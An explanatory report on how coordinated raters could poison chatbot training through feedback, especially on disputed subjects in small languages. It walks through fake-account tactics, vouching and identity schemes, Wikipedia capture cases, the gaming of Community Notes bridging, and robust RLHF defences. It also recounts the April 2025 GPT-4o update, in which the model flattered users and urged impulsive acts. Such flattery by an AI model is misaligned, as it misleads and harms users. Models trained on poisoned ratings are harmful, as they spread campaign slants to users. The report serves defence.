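A paid subscription costs more to fake. If it is $20 a month, 200 fake subscribers cost $4,000 a month, which would put off pranksters but probably not a political party. Counting only subscribers' ratings can also backfire. In the earlier example, 200 of the 5,000 raters were attackers. If all the attackers subscribed but only 5% of the honest raters did, counting only subscribers would raise the attackers' share from 4% to 45%.

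Websites have long treated each network address as one user, although a whole school may share an address and one operator can rent many. They also added puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) notes that by 2010 people were solving these puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand, and that programs can now solve them too. Some device makers confirm that a request comes from a genuine phone, but this doesn't show who is holding it or how many phones they own. Even Meta estimates that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones.

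Location is a poor test of whether someone belongs to a language community. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015, and hundreds of volunteers in mainland China use VPNs to edit it, according to Fast Company's *The war over Chinese Wikipedia is a warning for the open internet*. A location check would wrongly place these volunteers outside China. It would also exclude emigrants, while an attacker abroad could use a VPN to appear local.

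Language skill is more relevant, because someone who can't read an answer properly can't judge it. Fast Company also reports that an American teenager who knew little Scots wrote much of Scots Wikipedia over several years. A short language test might have caught that. But an attacker could now get a chatbot to complete a written test, and local nationalists could pass it themselves. The people most likely to fail might be emigrants' children who speak the language at home but never learned to write it.

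### Why fake accounts are always possible

Vouching and proof of personhood are meant to address a problem Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under unrealistic conditions. He was writing about networks of computers that share tasks such as storing files, but the same reasoning applies wherever participants can be identified only by the messages they send.

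Suppose a network tests each newcomer with a puzzle that takes the weakest computer a minute. An attacker with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and join as 50 participants. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create an unlimited number of false identities.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five conspirators can admit as many fake accounts as they like. If members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even one attacker with an ordinary computer can gain extra identities by presenting a different one to each group of five. 1,000 honest members could then vouch for 200 identities belonging to the same attacker.

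Preventing all this would require participants to have nearly equal resources. The network would also have to test everybody at once and require more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants in the system. Douceur considered these conditions unachievable on a large scale.

A chatbot company can act as the central authority, but it usually doesn't know who its users are, so it has to rely on a phone company, a bank or a government that does. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change could undermine this arrangement, as might happen if phone companies began selling very cheap extra numbers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he gave no method for ensuring that an authority issues only one certificate to each participant.

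### How Tournesol weights its contributors

Tournesol, a website run by an association in Switzerland, lets unverified people take part but limits their combined influence. It shows users two YouTube videos and asks which they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022), which describes the scoring system, reports that more than 10,000 active users have made over 190,000 comparisons.

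Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1. Users get the full score by confirming an email address from an organisation where nobody can easily create many addresses. A World Health Organization address would qualify, but a Proton Mail address would not, because anyone can open one.

Everyone else needs existing users to vouch for them. In the original design, described in *Tournesol* (2021), a user who vouches for an account confirms that it belongs to a human who has no other account on the site. They don't have to confirm that this person is honest or has good judgement.

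A voucher with trust $T$ who has vouched for $n$ people adds this much to each person's score:

$$0.8\times\frac{T}{5+n}$$

A fully trusted member who vouches for one person therefore gives them 0.13, and one who vouches for five people gives each of them 0.08. Because of the 5 in the formula, an extra vouch only slightly reduces the value of the earlier ones, so members have less reason to withhold vouches. Scores from several members add up, to a maximum of 1.

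If a corrupt member with full trust vouches for 200 fake accounts, which then all vouch for one another, the fake accounts' combined trust comes to about 3.6, less than that of four verified people. Hoang and colleagues prove that one fully trusted member's vouches can add at most 4 in total, however many accounts there are. The system still relies on the organisations that issue the email addresses, so it isn't an exception to Douceur's result, but it limits the damage when a member vouches for fake accounts.

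Tournesol's users wanted people without trusted status to have some say. For each video, the site gives the least trusted raters some extra weight, up to a combined limit of 2 plus 10% of the total trust of everyone who rated the video.

In the earlier example of a border dispute, 200 campaigners supplied 1,000 of the 1,050 ratings. Suppose the other 50 came from ten fully trusted people, and the company applied the same rule, weighting people instead of counting ratings. If the campaigners were fake accounts with no trust, they would have a combined weight of 3 against the ten people's 10, which would cut their share of the total from 95% to 23%. But if they were 200 real people with qualifying email addresses, their share would stay at 95%.

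Hoang and colleagues tested their system on simulated users, but assumed that everyone with a qualifying address was trustworthy. The tests therefore don't show what happens when trusted people organise a campaign.

In a small language, there might also be no trusted raters on a given subject. Unverified accounts would then have all the weight, but only 2 units in total. Tournesol pulls scores with little weight behind them towards zero, so these accounts could move a video's score by at most about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100. A chatbot company could weight its training examples in a similar way, but without a separate score for each subject, it couldn't guarantee a similar limit on how much these accounts change the model's answers.

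If accounts are trusted on the basis of their email addresses, researchers and officials are much more likely to qualify than farmers or pensioners. In a small country, the government might control many of the organisations whose addresses qualify and could create trusted accounts for its own campaign.

### Proving that each account is a different person

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, verifies people more directly. Its Orb, a spherical camera, photographs their faces and irises to confirm that each is a human who hasn't enrolled before. World says it has verified about 18 million people.

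In October 2026 World began offering its ID to all of Zoom's business customers, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. Its main use on Zoom is to show that a caller isn't a deepfake, which is a different problem from one person having 200 accounts.

Regulators and a court have objected to how World collects its data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had gathered there, and the Philippines ordered it to stop, both because it had offered people cryptocurrency in return for consent. If a chatbot company counted ratings only from people with a World ID, people in a country that had halted the scans could no longer join, and the few who had already enrolled would have more influence.

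Even a perfect scan proves only that a real person enrolled, and that person can let someone else use the account. Another scheme, Idena, tested all its members at the same time, as Douceur's result requires, but operators rented the members' accounts, according to Porcelli.

Regular face checks would make renting harder. World's face check runs on the user's own phone. According to *BioBind* (2026), a draft alternative runs on a cloud server that sees the raw face data, so stronger protection against renting could mean less privacy. Neither check would stop someone from paying the real owner to click thumbs-down.

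Government identity is the main alternative to scans. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Porcelli proposes that people show their wallet to one approved organisation, which would give them a limited number of anonymous tokens. They would use one token per website session, and the site would learn only that a real person had vouched for the visitor. The organisation would sign the tokens without seeing them, so it couldn't trace where people used them.

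People could sell their tokens, but each person would have only a limited number to sell. That limit is weak at present, because users can delete one pseudonym in their wallet and create another, which would entitle them to a new batch. The proposal would also exclude an undocumented migrant in Tallinn, and probably many Estonian speakers in Canada. A government could stop a critic from getting new tokens by cancelling the identity data in their wallet.

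### Croatian Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, commissioned an outside expert to investigate the Croatian edition and published the assessment in 2021. A small group had controlled the site from 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right accounts of history. According to the assessment, the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies" (quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*).

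One article described Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) interviewed 15 people who knew Wikipedia's governance, most of them editors of the Croatian or Serbian editions. As the Croatian edition's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, a second group of administrators took over without needing to outnumber everyone else. For a time, one of them was practically the only active member who could appoint new administrators. The group agreed on its positions in private chats, gave posts to friends, and blocked or banned people who objected.

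The group also controlled the checks on who was behind an account. Wikipedia gives a few trusted editors, called checkusers, access to technical data that can show whether several accounts belong to one person. A volunteer with powers across Wikipedia told Kharazian and colleagues that one of the group's leaders had installed two friendly checkusers, and that one of them later fabricated data to protect that leader.

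Serbian Wikipedia faced similar pressures but avoided this outcome, partly because it was more open. One of its founders recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month. This barely checked who people were, but it produced a larger and more varied set of administrators that was harder for one group to control. A chatbot company might also do better with many lightly checked raters than with a few thoroughly checked ones, but only if it could keep out mass-produced accounts.

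The Croatian group included both genuine and fake accounts. An editor quoted in *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) said its leader had an "army of socks", or fake accounts. Better checks would have removed those accounts and perhaps weakened the group, but its leaders would still have had their friends and their official positions.

Editors had been complaining since about 2007, but the group controlled the local complaint procedures. It lost power only when editors from outside the Croatian edition got involved. In November 2020 editors banned the leader from every edition through a Wikipedia-wide discussion, and volunteers removed many of the other administrators. The Foundation admitted that it hadn't properly understood the risks.

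The assessment recommended choosing administrators jointly with the closely related Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, and considering a merger. Either change would bring in more people who disagreed with one another. Training on ratings from several languages together can similarly dilute a local campaign. The assessment also warned that the banned administrators might return under new accounts.

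### The dispute over Chinese Wikipedia

The Foundation intervened more forcefully in the Chinese edition. In September 2021, after a year-long investigation, it banned seven users and removed the powers of 12 administrators. *News and notes* (2021), in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, reported that the case centred on an unofficial group called Wikimedians of Mainland China. The Foundation was concerned that the group had gained control of administrator posts by organising votes outside Wikipedia.

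Maggie Dennis, a vice president of the Foundation, told Fast Company that members had coordinated to promote a pro-Beijing viewpoint and threatened and physically assaulted other volunteers. The penalties removed a third of the edition's administrators.

Dennis's public statement also mentioned "infiltration" of positions with access to personal data, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). She said there was no evidence that the Chinese government had backed the banned editors, though many readers took the statement to mean a government operation. A veteran editor from mainland China told Oiwan Lam of Global Voices that the word "infiltration" was misleading, and that the real problem was a group whose members protected one another from the community's rules.

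Fast Company's investigation suggested that the editors enjoyed their influence, and that supporting Beijing helped them avoid official attention. Techyan, one of the banned editors, blamed politically motivated complaints from Hong Kong and Taiwan. He argued that the government couldn't have infiltrated a third of the administrators, because each needed at least 3,000 edits and had to win an election. These requirements are good evidence against a rushed attack with fake accounts, but weaker evidence against an organised group of real editors. A former editor described suspicious surges of votes from fake accounts in those elections.

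An administrator complained in The Signpost (2021) that the Foundation wouldn't explain its decision or accept an appeal. The Foundation said it had to protect people's privacy, but this meant outsiders couldn't check its evidence. Its trust-and-safety team had no fluent Mandarin speaker during the investigation. Estonian has far fewer speakers than Chinese, so a chatbot company might well have nobody who could investigate a dispute among Estonian-language raters.

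### Removing bad ratings without exposing the raters

Knowing who gave a rating helps most after a company has found a poisoning campaign. If the company still has a record of which account gave each rating, it can remove all the campaign's ratings and retrain the model without them. Anthropic removes the link to a user's ID before training, which protects the user but could make this clean-up harder.

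A company doesn't need to know raters' names to remove one rater's feedback. It could give each rater a random pseudonym and store only the pseudonym with the ratings. Porcelli's single-use tokens wouldn't be enough, because the company couldn't tell which ones came from the same person. The proposal's longer-term version would give each person one pseudonym per site for a limited period. A company could then remove a rater's feedback from that period without learning who they were, but no wallet offers this yet. The conversations could still identify people who had mentioned their job or home town.

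A list linking names to opinions on a border dispute would help a government find its critics. During the conflict over Chinese Wikipedia, some mainland editors discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the police, and one said it would be great to have their ID cards too. The Wikimedia Foundation temporarily withdrew some trusted editors' access to personal data because having it made them targets for pressure.

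Tournesol lets people rate videos privately, partly to protect those who might face retaliation for supporting criticism of a government or employer. But it gives private ratings half the weight of public ones, because outsiders can't check them for abuse. On a chatbot, the same rule would halve the influence of people afraid to disagree publicly, while nationalists who supported the official position could rate openly at full weight. If the company required identity documents, many of the frightened users would probably stop rating, and the campaign would face less opposition.

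## Can training be made to withstand hostile raters?

Training can withstand a small share of hostile raters, but most available methods fail once attackers supply the majority of ratings on a subject. The main exception is seeking ratings from people the attackers didn't choose, which works only if a company can find enough of them.

The methods range from simple limits on each account to RLHF methods with mathematical guarantees. The best-tested is the system X (formerly Twitter) uses to publish fact-checks. It has run for years with more than a million raters, but it doesn't train a chatbot.

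### Caps, medians and trimmed means

A cap limits how many ratings a company counts from one account. Suppose one person gives 1,000 ratings to answers about a border dispute, and ten others give five each. That person supplies 95% of the ratings, but a cap of five cuts that share to 9%. If the 1,000 ratings come from 200 people who give five each, the cap removes none of them.

Caps also discard honest feedback, because a few enthusiasts often do most of the rating. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the busiest 1% of raters in X's system supply 23.1% of the ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that 20% of raters supply 80% of ratings, and suggests capping or down-weighting the most active. Either measure could backfire against an organised campaign. If one enthusiast had given 30 of the 50 honest ratings on the dispute,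 a cap of five would cut the honest total to 25 while leaving all 1,000 of the campaign's ratings in place.

A company can also combine scores in a way that limits the effect of extreme ones, such as by using the median (the middle score) instead of the mean. Suppose 50 honest people score an answer, and their scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. The mean and median are both 0.70. If 30 hostile raters add zeros, the mean falls to 0.44, but the median falls only to 0.58.

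A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With 50 honest raters and 30 attackers who all give zeros, dropping 20% from each end removes only 16 of the zeros and gives an average of 0.45. Dropping 40% from each end removes them all and gives 0.58, so the company has to guess how many attackers there are. If 51 attackers gave zeros, they would outnumber the honest raters and the median would be zero.

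These methods don't fit chatbots very well. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only two values, so the median of a set of ratings is just a majority vote. A median also needs several people to rate the same answer, whereas a chatbot usually writes a new one for each user. The company would have to group similar answers or show the same ones to many people. DPO and KTO minimise an average over all the ratings, so without changes they lack the protection these methods provide.

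### How bridging works

Bridging counts approval for more when it comes from people who usually disagree. In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system predicts each rating with this formula:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, about 0.17 in X's data.
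- $i_u$ is the rater term, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- $i_n$ is the note term, which is high for notes that people of all views find helpful.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The system estimates people's viewpoints from their ratings alone, without being told anyone's politics. It finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers, so people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers.

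X's basic rule is to publish a note only if its note term exceeds 0.40. The note term is the approval left over after the system accounts for how generous the raters are (the rater term) and whether they share the note's viewpoint (the product).

Having more raters doesn't help by itself, as an example shows. Suppose 100 people with a viewpoint of +0.5 rate a note helpful (1) and 100 with a viewpoint of −0.5 rate it unhelpful (0). If the rater terms are zero, fitting the note's two numbers amounts to drawing a straight line through the ratings plotted against viewpoint. The line's height at a viewpoint of 0 is 0.5, and subtracting the mean of 0.17 gives a note term of 0.33, which is too low. If 900 more supporters arrive at +0.5, the average rating rises from 0.50 to 0.91, but the line doesn't move. If the opponents change their minds instead, the line becomes flat at 1 and the note term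 rises to about 0.83.

If only one side rates the note, the penalties determine the result. X's published settings penalise the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint term, so the system tends to attribute approval to viewpoint. If everyone with a viewpoint score of +0.5 calls a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the note term is about 0.37, regardless of how many raters there are.

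### Blocking notes and faking agreement

Hostile raters can still block notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, including some "bad raters" who marked helpful notes as unhelpful.

The code includes a reputation filter meant to stop hostile raters, which ignores anyone unless at least two-thirds of their ratings match the system's eventual verdicts. The filter removed most bad raters when there were few of them, but it failed when they made up about 12% of all raters and always misrated helpful notes. By then they had shifted the verdicts enough to look reliable, and no genuinely helpful note got through.

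In simulations, bad raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to block all of them, and the other side's notes were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate their own side's notes, bad raters could block 90% of the targeted notes with as little as 5% of the total. The simulations leave out some of X's safeguards and assume that bad raters can recognise which notes are truly helpful.

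Community Notes sometimes disappear after X publishes them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that ratings from people with opposing viewpoints contributed to this, but could not establish whether those raters were coordinating or honestly thought the notes were bad.

Attackers can also push a bad note over the threshold by pretending to disagree with one another. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this with X's data in *Gaming Consensus*. They trained a small model to predict a note's numbers from its text, then had 100 fake accounts each rate 100 existing notes as someone with a chosen viewpoint would. The accounts ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, so if several approved the same note, the system would treat this as agreement across the divide.

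Fewer than ten ratings from accounts in that range could lift 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure rose to 10.7% if attackers could reach the most extreme viewpoints. So few ratings could not lift any note that the system already classed as unhelpful. Ten accounts with phone numbers would cost about $30.50 for a month.

The team also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all at −0.5 and someone at −1 rates it unhelpful, the line through the ratings tilts and its height in the middle goes up.

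Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, and they point out that the attack would also have to get past other safeguards. For example, X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Based on this research, X has also started recalculating each note's score using only ratings it asked people for, and it blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing roughly $3,000.

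A chatbot company could copy this idea by asking randomly chosen speakers of a language to compare two answers about a disputed subject. In the earlier example, the 200 attackers among 5,000 raters would make up about 4% of the people asked, even if they had supplied nearly all the unsolicited ratings on that subject. The company would still need to stop one person from holding hundreds of accounts. It would also need enough people to ask, since asking 1% of 5,000 raters would reach only 50, and many of them would ignore the request.

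### Bridging in a small language

It is hard to find enough raters in small languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, found notes in 79 languages, but more than 90% of the notes were in five of them.

Andreou and Sirivianos examined how the number of ratings affects whether X publishes a Community Note. Of the 2.33 million notes they analysed, only 1,921 were in Greek script. These had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% overall. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68% and the Korean rate rose from 14.19% to 22.83%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate.

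The rule therefore doesn't seem to disadvantage most small languages, whose main problem is a lack of ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos say that accepting fewer ratings in those languages would be the riskiest remedy, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small community. They recommend recruiting more raters and suggest that machine translation could let speakers of other languages take part.

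More ratings wouldn't help when raters share a viewpoint, because the system learns viewpoints from disagreement and can only bridge divides that appear in the ratings. If a company applied bridging to one country's language, the main divide might be between left and right, and both sides might prefer the nationalist account of a border dispute. An answer giving that account would then appear to have broad support, and campaigners from both parties could promote it without hiding their allegiance.

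People who have submitted few ratings also pose a risk. The penalties pull their estimated viewpoints towards zero, where the system can't attribute their approval to bias. In the earlier example, unanimous approval from people at +0.5 gave a note term of 0.37. The same approval from people at +0.1 would give 0.79, well above the threshold.

Accounting for more kinds of disagreement in the formula could help. X represents a viewpoint with one number, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that two predict ratings better. They interpret one as left against right and the other as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The second scale may partly reflect region or language. A chatbot company might need another scale for a particular border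 dispute, and a small language may have too few ratings to estimate it.

Bridging would also be harder to apply to chatbots because it requires many people to rate the same items. On the other hand, X publishes its code and ratings, which makes it easy for attackers to work out viewpoints. A company that kept its ratings private would make this harder.

### Making it pointless to lie

Another approach is to design training so that raters gain nothing by misrepresenting what they want, a property economists call strategyproofness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that existing RLHF methods lack this property, and that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

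In one of their examples, one rater cares only about detail and another only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so training favours A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so training favours B. The first rater therefore gets an answer they prefer by lying, while the second gets one they value at zero.

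A fully strategyproof training method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible total satisfaction among $k$ raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses a classic result about elections, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

The team therefore proposed a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, such as detail or politeness, and takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then judges each possible chatbot behaviour by the plausible medians least favourable to it, and chooses the one that does best. Raters gain little by lying, because exaggerating a preference usually doesn't move the median.

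The guarantee assumes that a rater's opinion is a simple weighted sum of known features and that training can adjust each feature independently. If there are $d$ features and each rater makes $n$ comparisons, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers, the method falls short of the best result by at most about:

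$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second, so each rater has to make many more comparisons. With 200 raters and ten features, each would have to make 400,000 comparisons to bring the second part down to 1. This is only an upper limit, so the real shortfall could be much smaller, but five thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings per person are too few for a meaningful guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved these results but didn't run an experiment.

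The method doesn't assume that only a certain share of raters are dishonest, but it addresses what each person could gain by lying alone, not what a group could gain by lying together. It also does nothing about sincere raters. If most raters are nationalists who really prefer the slanted answer, the median will reflect their preference even if nobody lies.

### Guarantees against altered ratings

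Other researchers assume a limit on how much an attacker can change. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues studied a system that keeps learning from new human comparisons. Their attacker intercepts these comparisons and alters the results, which is more power than an ordinary user has. The attacker taught a simulated agent on an 11-by-11 grid to move down instead of right by making every action except the target action look worthless.

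Their defence assumes that the attacker can alter at most $C$ of the $m$ comparisons for each item, and that the company knows $C$. It collects many comparisons and raises each item's average score $\bar o$ (the share of comparisons it won) to:

$$\bar o+\frac{C}{C+m}(1-\bar o)$$

If ten of 100 comparisons may have been altered, an average score of 0.30 rises to 0.36. Low scores rise most, which makes the system more likely to keep trying options that an attacker may have marked down. The team proved that the system still learns nearly the best behaviour if $m$ is large enough compared with $C$.

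In the test, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time under attack, the same rate as an undefended agent with no attack. But the attack was extremely weak. The paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion simulated comparisons for each item, of which the attacker could alter about 5 million, or fewer than one in a million. In this setting, the guarantee holds only when the share is that small. Yang and colleagues also state that no defence is possible if there is no limit on what the attacker can alter.

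In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model after every update and uses what they see to choose the next bad example. They assume each new example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker. From this they calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the long-run average damage.

A company can use the certificate to choose its training settings. Smaller updates, for instance, reduce the effect of each bad example but also slow learning from honest ones. In image classification tests with 1–5% of examples poisoned, every attack the team tried did less damage than the certificate allowed.

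The team also tried the method on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. Well-chosen settings gave much lower limits on the damage than poorly chosen ones. This is the closest of these tests to a chatbot, but the reward model was very simple, a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks, the kind that chatbots use, to future work.

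### Why a guarantee can fail in one language

These guarantees depend on the attackers' share of the ratings. In the earlier worked example, attackers submitted 0.01% of all ratings, 17% of those in the language and 95% of those about the dispute.

| Defence | What it needs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Median of raters | Attackers in the minority on the subject | Fails if 200 campaigners face ten honest raters |
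| Bridging | Raters on both sides of the dispute | Could fail if the language's speakers mostly agree |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Raters who represent the public, with many comparisons each | Fails, because the campaigners control the median |
| Yang and colleagues | A known and very low limit on altered comparisons for each item | Fails, because the campaign supplies most ratings on the subject |
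| Bose and colleagues | A known attacker share (1–5% in the image tests) | Could hold for all ratings together, but not for the dispute |
| Asking random raters | An honest majority among those who reply | Could work if enough people reply |

A certificate for the whole stream could be correct and still miss damage in one language, just as a company's general tests can. The company could calculate a separate certificate for each language or subject, but a certificate can't make a large attack harmless. The simplest system that Bose and colleagues studied keeps a running average. If honest scores average 0.7 and attackers always give zero, the estimate settles at about 0.67 when attackers supply 5% of the scores, 0.58 at 17% and 0.04 at 95%. The certificate would have to allow for at least that much damage.

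The company would also have to state in advance what share of the feedback comes from attackers. It could choose a cautious figure for the whole stream, such as 5%, and probably be right, but the share in feedback about a single dispute in a small language might be zero for years and then reach 95% within a week.

### Ignoring campaigns without ignoring minorities

Any rule that gives less weight to unusual ratings also gives less weight to people with unusual opinions. X's experience suggests that such a rule can change how those people behave.

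In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that goes up when someone's ratings match the system's eventual verdicts and down when they don't. New volunteers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre.

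New people joining could explain some of this, so the team also followed 1,202 people who were active both before and after. Among them, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. That fits the idea that people began to rate as they expected the majority to. However, the new score may not be the only cause, because X opened Community Notes to the US public in October 2022, according to the participation study *Community Notes*.

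Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead. Their method predicts each person's ratings from their usual harshness and viewpoint, then measures how far the actual ratings stray from those predictions. Someone whose ratings stray half as far as another person's counts four times as much, even if they nearly always disagree with the majority. The method predicted new ratings better than X's did. It would be fairer to an honest minority, but it could also help a disciplined campaign, because people following instructions tend to rate very consistently.

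Bridging instead protects minorities by letting them block what the majority wants. If Estonian and Russian speakers in Estonia disagreed about an answer, neither group could get it approved alone. A campaign could use the same power to block a fair answer, as the bad raters did in the simulations by Truong and colleagues.

On X, a blocked note doesn't appear, but a chatbot still has to reply. If a company ignored ratings that weren't shared across the divide, the chatbot would keep giving whatever account it had learned from web text and from its training in other languages. That would thwart both a nationalist campaign and local people trying to correct an account that was wrong from the start.

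## What would catch a poisoned update before it reaches everyone?

Testing each language separately before release would probably catch a crude campaign, but it could miss a small change on a subject nobody thought to test. The best-documented failure of release tests is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter its users, though no attacker was involved. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then relied on users' reactions when deciding whether to release it, and a campaign could exploit that reliance on users at both stages.

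### The GPT-4o update

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

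An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user ratings. Training favours the honest answer if user ratings make up less than a third of the total weight, and the flattering one if they make up more. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

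The automated tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but no release test measured it, and OpenAI hadn't specifically asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the good test results over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

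The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that attributes the problem to the company's focus on short-term feedback.

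OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates, which it hadn't done this time. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. That commitment would help most against a regional campaign, if at least one tester could read the campaign's language.

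OpenAI also said it might add an earlier trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. That could help a poisoning campaign, because an organised group would have a strong reason to volunteer.

### Why a user trial can approve a poisoned model

If the people whose ratings trained a model also judge its A/B test, the test tends to repeat any bias in their ratings. With GPT-4o, users rewarded agreeable answers in training and then liked the agreeable model in the test. The problem is worse if many of the raters belong to a poisoning campaign.

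In the earlier example, 200 campaigners gave 1,000 ratings to answers about a border dispute, and honest users gave 50. Suppose training on those ratings raises the share of slanted answers from 10% to 50%. The company then tries the new version on a random tenth of users and keeps another tenth on the old version for comparison. In each group, about 20 campaigners would give 100 ratings on the dispute, and honest users would give five.

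If campaigners approve only slanted answers and honest users approve only unslanted ones, approval on this subject would be about 14% for the old version and 50% for the new one, so the poisoning would look like a large improvement in the trial.

The company might miss this result, because the campaign supplied only 0.01% of its ratings worldwide. The change would be too small to notice in a trial that reported one figure for all users. Reporting each language separately would make it visible, but as an apparent improvement.

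Asking randomly chosen speakers of the language, as X does with its raters, would work better. If 4% of those chosen were campaigners, approval would fall from 87% to 50% under the same assumptions.

### Asking the same questions before and after

Ordinary test scores are unlikely to reveal a regional campaign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that standard performance measures usually expose poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but that poisoning aimed at a few answers is much harder to stop. It also describes attacks on a subpopulation, meaning a group of cases with something in common, such as questions in one language. These attacks need only a small number of poisoned examples in proportion to the size of the group. NIST cites a study showing that defending against them is, in general,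 impossible, although the study covered systems that classify things, not chatbots.

A company could write a fixed set of questions about contested local subjects in each language, ask both the old and new versions of the model, and compare the answers. Reviewers could avoid deciding who is right about a border by recording things that are easy to count, such as which country's place names an answer uses, whose grievances come first, and whether it presents a disputed claim as fact.

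The company would have to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. If slanted answers rose from 10% to 20%, it would need about 200 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 10% to 12%, it would need about 3,800 from each.

Comparing languages helps distinguish a campaign from a general change in the model. If the share of slanted answers rose by 20 percentage points in Estonian but by only two in English and Finnish, the company should look closely at the Estonian ratings. But if the slant spread between languages, as it did in some of the experiments, the rise would be similar everywhere and could look like an ordinary effect of the update.

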